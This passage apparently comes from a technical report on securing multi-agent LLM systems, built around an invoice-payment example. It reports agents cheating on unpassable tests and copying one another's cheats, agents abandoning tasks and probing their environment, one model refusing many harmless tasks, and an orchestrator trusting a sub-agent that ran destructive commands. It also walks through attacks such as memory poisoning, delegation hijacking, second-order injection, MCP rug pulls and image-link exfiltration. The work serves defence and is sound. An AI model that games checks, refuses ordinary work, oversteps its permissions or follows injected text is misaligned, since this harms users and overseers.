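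The 68.9% includes exposure in internal messages between agents, so it doesn't show how often outsiders saw the data. It also isn't directly comparable with the single-agent figure, because a single agent has no such messages. The exposure is more or less serious depending on who can read them, and it matters much more if a contractor can search the logs or one of the agents can email a supplier.

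Limits on each agent separately may not be enough. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider a chain of N agents in which agent i has a secret Sᵢ and its output may reveal at most εᵢ about that secret. They prove an upper bound on what the final output O_N reveals about all the secrets together:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ.

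For four agents, each with the limit ε, the bound is 8ε + 4ε + 2ε + ε = 15ε. They conclude that leakage early in the chain matters most. In their experiments, leakage also grew with chain length.

The doubling is probably more an artifact of the proof than a property of real systems. If each agent's other inputs are independent of everything earlier in the chain, later processing can't add information about an earlier secret. The bound is then the sum of the individual limits, or 4ε for four agents. Shared state breaks that independence, because a later agent can combine a harmless-looking message with another entry that reveals the message's meaning. A privacy test therefore has to cover the whole system.

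Leaks between customers can have a simpler cause. Searching a shared memory for "brochure prices" may return a competitor's quote because it is the closest match. The code should restrict the search to the right customer before looking for matches. Telling the model to ignore other customers' entries is a much weaker safeguard, since those entries are by then already in its context window.

### Faults that need no attacker

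Suppose Marlow Print sends two honest invoices for €2,500 each against an order worth €4,180, and two runs process them at the same time. Each run reads that €4,180 remains on the order, so it approves and pays its invoice, then records a new balance of €1,680. The company has paid €5,000, which is €820 too much, but its records show €1,680 left on the order.

Each run acted on a stale read, meaning a value that had changed by the time the run paid. The second write also replaced the first, which is called a lost update. Making payments safe to retry wouldn't help, because the runs paid different invoices.

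Cai and colleagues demonstrated a stale read in OpenClaw. The main agent checked that a file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a child agent changed the word to "COMPROMISED". The record of the successful check remained, even though the file no longer contained "SAFE". The child agent in this test was hostile, but an honest agent updating the file could have caused the same fault.

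The standard database solution is to give each value a version number and accept a write only if the version hasn't changed since the agent read it. If both runs read version 12 of the order, the first to reserve €2,500 creates version 13. The database rejects the second reservation, and that run has to read the balance again. It finds €1,680, which is too little, and sends the invoice to an employee. Each run has to reserve the money before paying, because rejecting a write afterwards doesn't reverse the payment.

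Cai and colleagues propose a similar log of changes that agents check before acting. They note that the check is more reliable in the code that saves the result than in the agent's instructions, because a model might ignore a warning that its information is out of date. Version checks only prevent an agent from unknowingly acting on an old value, and can't tell a hostile change from an honest one.

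### Storage design and its costs

It is safest not to store bank account numbers in agent memory. The company already has a supplier database with controls on who may change it, so a second copy in the agents' notes adds risk for little benefit. Agent memory is better suited to information that is useful but not decisive, such as Marlow Print's usual delivery time.

Separate stores for each customer would stop MINJA in its basic form, because the attacker's questions would poison only the attacker's own memory. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack another user's account, but that is much harder than asking a few questions. The main drawback is that an agent can no longer learn from other customers' cases, which is often why developers share memory. Separate stores for each agent limit leaks inside the team, but the agents then need another way to share the information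 the task requires.

Write permissions can be narrower than read permissions. For example, Reader could write to an area for unverified supplier claims, while only an employee could move a claim into the area that Payer reads. Stored procedures need the strictest rules because, as *StegoMemory* explains, changing a stored workflow or tool definition can affect how an agent chooses its actions, while changing a fact affects what it knows. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) applies controls when an agent writes an entry, retrieves it, promotes it or reuses another agent's entry. Each extra check can delay or block useful information, and human approval takes staff time.

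Provenance labels are useful only if summaries keep them. A cautious rule is to treat a summary as no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy source, so the note about Marlow Print's bank would still carry the label "unverified email". But most notes in the invoice system draw on some email, so nearly everything may end up labelled unverified. Storing one fact per entry, instead of one summary per run, reduces this problem but takes more space and more searches.

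Srivastava and He suggest that an agent should sign each record after a task succeeds and later ignore unsigned records. This would block the records in their attack, which came from an outside document. It would do less against MINJA, where the agent produces the false reasoning. In the web-shop test, the system stored a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, and the attack still worked. An attacker who uses the system can also approve a record that the agent got wrong.

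Labels should also record which entries each entry was derived from. Lin and colleagues describe a study of an agent that learned new skills from its stored ones. After harmful skills lowered the agent's performance, removing them recovered little of the loss, and removing everything the agent had derived from them recovered more, but not all.

Expiry dates limit how long a false note can do damage. Torra and Bras-Amorós recommend that unverified information expire. If claims about suppliers lasted 30 days, the November note would be gone by January, but an attacker who knew the rule could send the email a week before an invoice was due. Lin and colleagues warn against keeping entries based on how often agents use them, because a poisoned entry that agents retrieve often would survive while genuine entries disappear.

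Expired entries may not be erased. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) explains that vector databases, which support search by meaning, often just mark an entry as deleted, and that removing it requires a resource-intensive clean-up. This is a problem when a customer has a legal right to have data erased. Versioned entries let staff see when an account number changed and restore the old one, but they also preserve data that the company may have promised to delete.

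Some defences add to agents' memory instead of restricting it. Peigné and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, gave agents false memories of having handled malicious input safely. This reduced the spread of hostile instructions, but the agents tended to cooperate less well. A company that tries this should measure how many ordinary tasks its agents still complete.

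## Messages between agents: spreading instructions and hijacked delegation

A malicious message can cause harm within a single run, whereas a poisoned memory entry can sit unread for months. Sometimes each agent that reads a malicious instruction passes it on to others. In control-flow hijacking, the attack redirects the orchestrator's delegation so that an uncompromised agent with more authority carries out the harmful step.

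The invoice system calls its agents in a fixed order, so an attacker has little opportunity to hijack delegation. Suppose the company replaces the plain program with a manager agent that reads each report and decides which agent to call next.

### How a web page can choose the next agent

Reader opens a supplier's tracking page and finds what looks like an error message, which says that delivery details will appear once the customer confirms its account with a small payment. Reader can't make payments, so it does nothing more than report the error to the manager. The manager's job is to get past obstacles, so it asks Payer to send the money. The request looks routine to Payer because it comes from the agent that always gives it work.

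In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested attacks of this kind on three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In a typical target system, an orchestrator directs one agent that reads files or web pages and another that runs code. The attacker controls only the content of a file or page, and succeeds if the system runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. The AutoGen orchestrators included Magentic-One, a forerunner of Microsoft's Magentic pattern, and Selector, which uses a model to pick the next speaker.

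When the agents ran on GPT-4o, attacks from web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attacks succeeded every time. The hijacking attack worked even on agents that resisted both direct requests for the harmful action and ordinary indirect injections.

An ordinary injection works only if the agent that reads it takes the harmful action itself, and that agent may refuse or lack the tool. In a hijack, the agent only has to pass on what it read. The request then looks to the orchestrator like another agent's finding, which Triedman and colleagues call laundering. The agent that runs the code gets its task from the orchestrator and may never see the page that contained the injection.

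Some attacks succeeded even though an agent had recognised the content as unsafe or refused to act. Developers build orchestrators to look for another way to finish a task when a step fails, for example because a website is down. An orchestrator may handle an agent's refusal the same way.

Paul and Nandy rated attacks through the orchestrator as the most damaging in their six-agent test, because these attacks let one compromised agent cause the whole system to fail. They also list a variant in which an agent requests work from agents outside the intended chain, so monitoring the orchestrator alone isn't enough.

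Triedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the Gemini 1.5 family, which are now old, so their measured success rates are a poor guide to how often the attack would work today. The explanation of why it works doesn't depend on those models and has held up better than the success rates. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) cites a follow-up by Jha and colleagues on breaking and repairing defences against the attack.

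### What changes with 2026 models

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the AgentDojo test set to teams in which an orchestrator directs two to four specialist agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

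That is a large improvement, but the attacks came from an existing benchmark and didn't adapt to the target, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading 0% as immunity. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, so some of its resistance may have been a general tendency to refuse. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite let through only 2.1% of attacks, probably because it struggled with tasks in general, completing just 28% of the harmless ones.

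The same paper shows why better protection for each agent may not be enough. The researchers built three agents on GPT-5.2 and protected each one with CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps without seeing outside data, and a second model, which has no tools, handles that data. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted text in the applicant database instructing the agents to email the data to an outside address.

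CaMeL worked for the database agent and the orchestrator, whose plans didn't change. But the orchestrator then included the summary in a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. Its planning model therefore treated the planted text as part of the job and added an email to the attacker.

This is one constructed example, but the researchers also prove that the weakness is general. If an agent can include a tool's output in a request to another agent, outside text can change the second agent's plan on at least one task, however well each agent is protected separately. In their benchmark, protecting each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another in this way. A company that already protects its agents individually should therefore examine the requests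 between them most closely.

Attackers can send a false fact instead of an instruction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this on two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. They wrote 180 questions about fictional facts and put the answers in a store of files, then planted forgeries that contradicted the genuine records. Each forgery had two flaws a careful reader could spot. It was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

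The table shows how often the forgery led to a wrong answer. In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the weak one was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra.

| Tool and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weak model reads them alone | Strong model relies on the weak one | Strong model relies on a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false annotation | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
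| Claude Code, five forged documents | 0.6% | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Codex, false annotation | 0% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 0.6% |
| Codex, five forged documents | 55.0% | Not tested | 67.8% | Not tested |

In the first three rows, delegation did little harm unless the reader was a weaker model than the orchestrator. With five forged documents, Opus 5 detected the missing reference line in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. When Haiku 4.5 read them for it, only 96 of the 180 reports mentioned the missing line. Opus 5 accepted the forgery in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84.

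A weak reader adds risk mainly where a strong one would have caught the problem, so Wang and Mannby's conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is too simple. The last row shows that GPT-5.6-sol fell for the five documents more than half the time on its own. When the researchers removed the two flaws from another type of forgery, both tools accepted it nearly every time, with or without delegation. The researchers also forced the tools to delegate, and they measured wrong answers about a fictional archive rather than harmful tool calls.

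The result still matters when a company decides how much to spend on each agent's model. Reader handles a lot of text, so the company might well give it the cheapest model and save the expensive one for Reviewer. But Reader is the only agent that sees the supplier's email, and Reviewer can't notice a suspicious detail that Reader leaves out.

### The design faults behind a hijack

In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, the security company Trail of Bits describes pajaMAS, a set of small programs it built. Most use a web agent and a code agent, and each isolates a fault that would be hard to pick out in a business system. The programs show that a hijack is possible but don't measure how often it works.

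| Design fault | What happens in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| A powerful agent trusts a weak one | A web page leads the web agent to hand code to the code agent, which runs it |
| Nobody checks a tool's output | A tool with a reassuring name adds hostile instructions to search results |
| Outside text can become a standing preference | One page stores a preference for running code without asking, and a later page supplies the code |
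| Private data, outside text and a way out meet in one session | The web agent reads medical records, then a page gets it to copy them into code that sends them out |
| Agents form a loop | The code agent creates a web page, and the web agent reads it and calls the code agent again |
| A check covers only one entrance | A filter screens web content, but the attack arrives in the web address |

Trail of Bits suggests recording the provenance of each input as it moves through the system. Ordinary code could then block sequences that should never happen. In the invoice system, it would reject any request from Reader that reached Payer without passing through Records and Reviewer, regardless of the request's content. This would stop the false error message in the earlier example even if the manager acted on it.

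The last fault is easy to introduce by accident, because teams often add a filter to the agent that caused an incident. Trail of Bits recommends placing checks in the code that connects the agents. If an agent runs the check itself, an attacker may get it to report that the check passed.

An attack can also aim solely to create a loop. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes one against CrewAI, in which an agent reads reviews before buying a product. A malicious site asks the agent for its role, as if for a registration form. A second site shows a forged policy that requires an agent in another role to verify the reviews. The first agent delegates the verification to that agent, which delegates part of it back. CrewAI treats each delegation as a tool call that finishes only when the other agent replies, so the calls wait on each other until the run crashes. This is one of the few attacks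 that clearly require several agents, because a single agent has no other agent to delegate to.

### The ServiceNow case

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published a similar finding about Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research on cloud software, had planted instructions in a record that a fairly harmless agent would read. That agent recruited more powerful agents to carry out the instructions, and these could read and change other records and email their contents. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on at the time.

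By default, Now Assist put new agents in the same team and made them discoverable to each other. The agents normally ran with the permissions of the employee who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the text they read. Someone with little access could therefore leave instructions in a record and wait for an administrator to ask an agent about it. This is the confused deputy problem, with an extra agent between the attacker and the deputy.

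Costello described it as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a bug, according to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025). ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. That is fair in a narrow sense, because a feature that lets agents find help will also let a hijacked agent find help. But it leaves each customer to discover that the default configuration isn't safe.

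TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* lists three remedies: human supervision, disabling the setting that lets agents override it, and monitoring. AppOmni also recommends separating agents by duty, which seems the most useful measure because an agent can't recruit another agent it can't reach. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, so its support for monitoring should carry less weight.

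### Instructions that spread through a team

One well-placed message can be enough to hijack delegation, but reaching many agents takes an instruction that agents pass on to one another. Triedman and colleagues discuss an early example, Prompt Infection, a 2024 attack whose text instructed each agent to do something harmful and to copy the text into its output, which the next agent then read.

In the invoice system, an attacker's request wouldn't need to be copied from agent to agent, because other agents would read it in the shared list. Spreading a request is harder when agents exchange separate messages and decide for themselves what to repeat.

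*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied that harder case. Six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had a system prompt that promoted an idea and urged it to spread the idea by private message. A model generated many variants of these prompts over several generations, and the researchers kept those that spread best. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file ended up clearly advocating the idea.

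A harmless idea, such as a passion for protecting whales, could spread even among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, the agents abandoned their coding task to pursue the new goal and started probing the environment they were running in. Even a harmless idea could hurt a business if it distracts agents from work such as processing invoices.

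The layout of the team strongly affected how far the idea spread. When the first agent could message only one colleague, the idea seldom spread beyond that colleague. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the agents' system prompts made them almost immune. Such a warning is easy to add, but it may make agents less cooperative, as general safety instructions did in the tests by Peigné and colleagues.

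The attacker in this case started with control of a fellow agent's standing instructions, which an outsider who can only send email doesn't have. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but limited, and I think that is right for most companies. An instruction needs only one hop to get from Reader to Payer, so long-range spread is a smaller worry than a single hijacked request.

### Whether agents trust each other too much

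It is hard to test whether models obey other agents more readily than users, because many systems, including AutoGen's sample code, present messages from both to the model in the same way. In the teams that Peters-Gill and colleagues studied, each specialist agent treats the agent above it as its user.

In simulations with 18 models, Wang and Mannby tried to change a model's correct answer with either a forged document or another agent's unsupported claim. Models that resisted one were often vulnerable to the other. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the forged document every time but never accepted the unsupported claim. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the document only 5% of the time and the claim 13% of the time.

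The newest models have therefore largely stopped accepting claims from other agents that merely insist, but they still accept claims from agents that appear to be reporting evidence. Wang and Mannby delivered the same false report in two ways, and models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a sub-agent's result, but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. A sub-agent's result arrives through the same channel as a database lookup, which may be why models treat it as data.

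Claimed expertise can also make a model more likely to give in. When the models couldn't see the original text, GPT-5.5 never gave in to an ordinary peer but gave in to a supposed expert in 20 of 180 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in 133 times to the peer and 168 times to the expert. When they could see the original text, 12 of the 13 models in this test resisted every time, even when the expert cited a source.

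*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes an orchestrator that trusted a sub-agent because it was labelled as a top model, when it was actually a weaker one. A user had asked the orchestrator to free up disk space with a cleaning tool whose script contained destructive commands. The orchestrator listed the script's folder without reading the script, then gave the whole job to the sub-agent. The sub-agent ran the script and reported that it had recovered 476 MB, and the orchestrator accepted the report without asking anyone to verify it. This is a single run, but it shows why an agent's description of itself shouldn't decide how much authority it gets.

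Models are getting better at detecting unreliable agents. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes sent false information. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the unreliable scout by comparing them. As false reports became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. In the invoice system, Reader's reports about an email don't overlap with any other agent's view of it, so even a model that is good at detecting false reports would have little to compare.

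### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other when nobody is attacking them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rule against test-specific code to pass the faulty test.

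When agents running on GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code, which a program labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A company may give its agents a similar hint whenever it tells them how an automated check works.

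Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission, but it isn't the only reason they copy cheats. A cheat in the record also shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. This would explain why rejecting cheats offered limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Announcing that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

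Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When a cheat had no label, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning in the team chat. When the record already marked the cheat "accepted", 82% still cheated after the same warning. A second warning reduced cheating further. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

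Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

The effect also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't settle which vendor's models are safer.

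All of these tasks were programming problems with a test that couldn't be passed honestly, and similar situations arise in business systems. Suppose payments above €5,000 need a manager's approval, the manager is on holiday, and one agent splits a €9,000 invoice into two payments, which the payment program accepts. Other agents that read the shared record will find a method that works and appears to have official approval. The experiments don't show how often this would happen with invoices, but they are a good reason not to record an action as "accepted" when a program merely didn't reject it.

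### When review by other agents helps

The main counterargument is that adding agents is an easy way to make a system safer, because the extra agents can catch mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of fraudulent invoices, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of fraudulent invoices will get past all three (0.1³).

The calculation depends almost entirely on independence. Let s be the share of fraudulent invoices that fool every reviewer for the same reason, and r the chance that a reviewer misses one of the others. With k reviewers, the chance that all of them miss a fraudulent invoice is

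s + (1 − s)rᵏ.

If s is 8% and r is about 2.2%, each reviewer still misses 10% overall. But three reviewers together miss 8%, which is 80 times the 0.1% they would miss if their errors were independent. Adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 8%.

Reviewers that run on the same model may well share mistakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. In another, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two projects. Those with similar projects hit similar failures. Neither experiment tested fraud detection, but both suggest that copies of one model act less independently than the same number of people would.

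Using different models doesn't help if they all rely on the same bad evidence. Wang and Mannby had an attacker mislead one agent, which then reported its conclusion to a second agent that couldn't see the source. They tried five models from three companies in the second role. When the first agent was misled, the second repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When the second agent also saw the source, it was never wrong in 780 trials.

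Yang and colleagues make the same point about votes and other group decisions, where shared models, context or sources can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. For example, if three reviewers read the same note from Reader, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to three.

Discussion can even lose evidence that one agent has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time. So a reviewer agent with a crucial doubt may never raise it, or may drop it once the others agree.

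Review works better when the reviewer checks the original evidence. In a small test on a real coding tool, Wang and Mannby found 15 errors in 40 runs without a reviewer's check. Requiring a quotation from the original record reduced the errors to 3 in 40, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1 in 40. The difference between the two remedies could easily be due to chance. A company that tries the warning should also count how many genuine records its reviewers start to reject.

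Giving Reviewer the supplier's email also exposes Reviewer to injection, which is a reason to limit its output to "yes" or "no". The timing of a check matters too. In another run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a later check contradicted a sub-agent's report but could only describe the change the sub-agent had made, not reverse it.

For the invoice system, a policy check against the account on file would add more protection than a second Reviewer, which would add little because it reads the same shared list. If the supplier really has changed banks, an employee can confirm this by calling the number in the company's own database, not the one in the email.

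## External tools: credentials, connectors and flaws in framework code

A hijacked agent can't move money until another system accepts its request. The payment service receives an account number, an amount and a credential, such as a secret key, but not the supplier's email or Payer's reason for the payment. The credential largely determines whether the payment goes through.

### Whose credentials each call uses

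Suppose an employee starts the Marlow Print task, and the company has connected its database through an MCP server, which offers the database to agents as a set of tools. A common arrangement would look like this:

| Hop | Credential | What the receiving side can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to invoice program | The employee's login | Which employee is asking |
| Invoice program to Records | None, because both run in one program | Nothing |
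| Records to MCP server | A service account for the whole invoice system | That the invoice system is calling |
| MCP server to database | The MCP server's own database account | That the MCP server is calling |
| Payer to payment service | The same service account | That the invoice system is calling |

The invoice program doesn't pass on the employee's identity. The database log therefore lists the MCP server as the source of every query, and no one can later tell from it which employee looked up a competitor's prices.

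The company could instead pass the employee's own credentials along the whole route. The agents could then do no more than the employee, but an injected instruction would have all of that employee's permissions. In the ServiceNow case, an attacker only had to wait for an administrator to start a task. If each agent had separate credentials, Reader couldn't make a payment even if the finance director started the task, but the database still couldn't distinguish a director's request from a trainee's.

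A shared service account has neither protection, and it can leak data without any attack. Suppose a warehouse employee is allowed to start invoice checks but not to see prices. The employee asks whether Marlow Print is more expensive than other printers. Records runs the query through an account that can read every table, and the answer includes the competitors' prices. This is the confused deputy problem, though the user in the attacker's role may just be curious.

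Telling Records to respect each employee's permissions is a weak fix because the model may not follow the instruction. A better fix is for ordinary code to attach the employee's verified identity to each query and for the database to apply that person's permissions. The identity can't be a parameter that the model fills in, or injected text could change it.

An MCP server can cause the same problem if it gets authorization through one legitimate interaction, stores it for the whole server and reuses it for later calls from other agents. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) calls this caller identity confusion. If a finance manager connects the payment system in the morning, a trainee's agent may be able to use that connection in the afternoon. The server does have an authorization check, so a reviewer who only asks whether one exists would miss the flaw.

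### Delegated, narrow and short-lived credentials

OAuth is the usual way to let a program act for a user without giving it the user's password. The user approves the program's request, and an authorization server issues an access token, a string that the program presents with each call. A token can have a scope (what it permits), an audience (the service it is for) and an expiry time. Most are bearer tokens, which anyone who has a copy can use.

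In the invoice system, ordinary code could request a token after Reviewer approves the invoice. Ideally, the token would let Payer make only one payment of €4,180 to account 55300417 on behalf of the employee, and would expire after ten minutes. A thief who found it in a log the next day could not use it. Many payment services offer only broader scopes, such as permission to make any payment, and the company would then have to enforce the finer limits in its own code.

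A short token lifetime protects mainly against theft and does little against injection, because a hijacked Payer uses the token while it is still valid. The restriction to the account on file would stop the fake bank account change.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the current MCP specification released in July 2026, requires each server to reject tokens issued for other services. A server that calls another system must get a separate token for it and may not pass on the one it received. If the database server forwarded the employee's token instead, both systems would have to accept it, so anyone who stole it from one could use it on the other. The database's logs could also attribute the request to the wrong program.

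The specification recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also recommends that a program start with a few low-risk scopes and request more when an operation needs them. But if the server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the program requests every scope the server lists. If a developer lists every scope for convenience, agents can end up with very broad tokens.

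The move to a stateless protocol created another place to check permissions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished payment batch, now returns a handle. The agent sends it back as an ordinary tool argument. In the invoice system, that handle could end up in the shared list, where every agent can read it. The security guide says servers must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity and should tie each handle to an authenticated user. That protects one employee's batch from other employees, but it can't distinguish Reader from Payer if both use the same service account.

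OAuth also doesn't record how a request reached the agent that made it. If a manager agent delegates to Records and Records calls a tool, the token authenticates only the last step, as *AIP* (2026) points out. *AIP* proposes a protocol that would send the chain of delegation with the request. This record would help an investigator, but like a signed message, it wouldn't show whether a supplier's email had influenced the request.

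### What an MCP server can do to an agent

The operator of an MCP server can influence a connected agent's model through both the descriptions of the tools and the results the tools return. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), quotes the protocol's own statement that it "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The guidance predates the July specification, but most of its advice concerns how companies set up their servers and still applies.

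The agency describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, even though the WhatsApp server worked as intended.

The malicious server in that demonstration showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a hostile one after its second use. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, says that current client programs don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

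Changes after approval are common, and most are probably innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% (about 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry) had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 370 cases, the address moved to a different host while the registered name stayed the same. This could happen because an attacker took over the server or because the developer switched hosting companies.

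*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found much less change. Of the 19,099 servers it followed for 89 days, only 8.6% ever had their descriptions rewritten. The two results are compatible, because Kraishan counted more kinds of change, over up to a year, and only among servers with several versions. Neither study measured changes in the tool descriptions that models read, since the registry doesn't store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) did look at the tools, and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools in the servers it followed by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%.

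A company can catch changed descriptions by storing a fingerprint of every tool's name, description and parameters when it approves a server. Ordinary code then blocks any tool whose fingerprint changes until someone reviews the new version. The company should check every server regularly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that focusing on servers with a history of changes misses some of the descriptions that need another review.

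A fingerprint can't detect new behaviour behind an unchanged description. *ProbeID* (2026) tests for this by repeating recorded calls and comparing the answers. Over eleven weeks, the answers of seven tools changed although no server's version number did. One of the seven reported current conditions, so its answers were expected to change. In simulated rug pulls, the check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. In another test, it refused only three of seven changes, and three of the four it accepted had just one recorded call to compare. The method also suits lookups better than payments, which are risky to repeat as a test.

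If the company runs its own copy of a server, an outside operator can't change the code without warning. The NSA recommends this where possible, especially for private data. The company then has to install security updates itself, and a local copy that fetches supplier pages can still return hostile text. Tool output therefore needs to be treated as untrusted, like email, even when the server is trustworthy.

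### How many public servers lack a login

A server without a login is mostly a danger to the company that runs it, because anyone who finds the server can call its tools without going through an agent. Three studies from 2026 give very different figures for how common this is:

| Study | What it examined | Servers with no login |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 servers | 9.6% flagged, or about 6.8% after correcting for false alarms |
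| Padilla | 464 live servers on 21 July | 22.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers found servers. Kraishan scanned published code, including code for servers that run only on a user's own computer. The other two studies looked for servers reachable from the internet.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, and in places it treats all of those servers as unauthenticated. The figure could mislead readers because many of the servers may have used a fixed key or token, which is usually weaker than OAuth but still restricts access. The tests also led to 68 vulnerability reports, so the servers did have real problems.

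Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, checked a random selection of the open servers and found that most looked like tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. A company can look for this mistake by scanning its own network for MCP servers, as the NSA advises.

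OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested. The sample leaves out many better-protected servers, because the researchers could test only those that let new client programs register automatically, and excluded 316 with strict corporate access controls. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the sample. The July specification deprecates that registration method, although servers may keep supporting it for compatibility.

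### Data theft through links, images and email

An agent can leak data even without a tool for sending it. Suppose a chat window displays images in an agent's answers, and injected text gets the agent to include an image whose web address contains a competitor's prices. The user's browser requests that address to load the image, and the prices appear in the site operator's log. A link works the same way if the user clicks it.

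EchoLeak, an attack that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used an image address to leak private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the employer's private files. It then put private data into an image address, which the browser loaded without a click.

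Microsoft had defences at several points, and each had a gap. The email addressed its instructions to the human reader, so the injection classifier missed them. Copilot removed outside links written in the usual format but not those in a less common one. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would forward the request elsewhere.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) affected a hosted service, so customers have no version number to check. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. The attack involved a single assistant, not a multi-agent system.

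ForcedLeak, disclosed by Noma Security in September 2025, worked in a similar way against Salesforce Agentforce. The attacker put instructions in the description field of a public sales-enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it looked up customer data and put it in an image address. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of trusted sites, but one domain on that list had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5.

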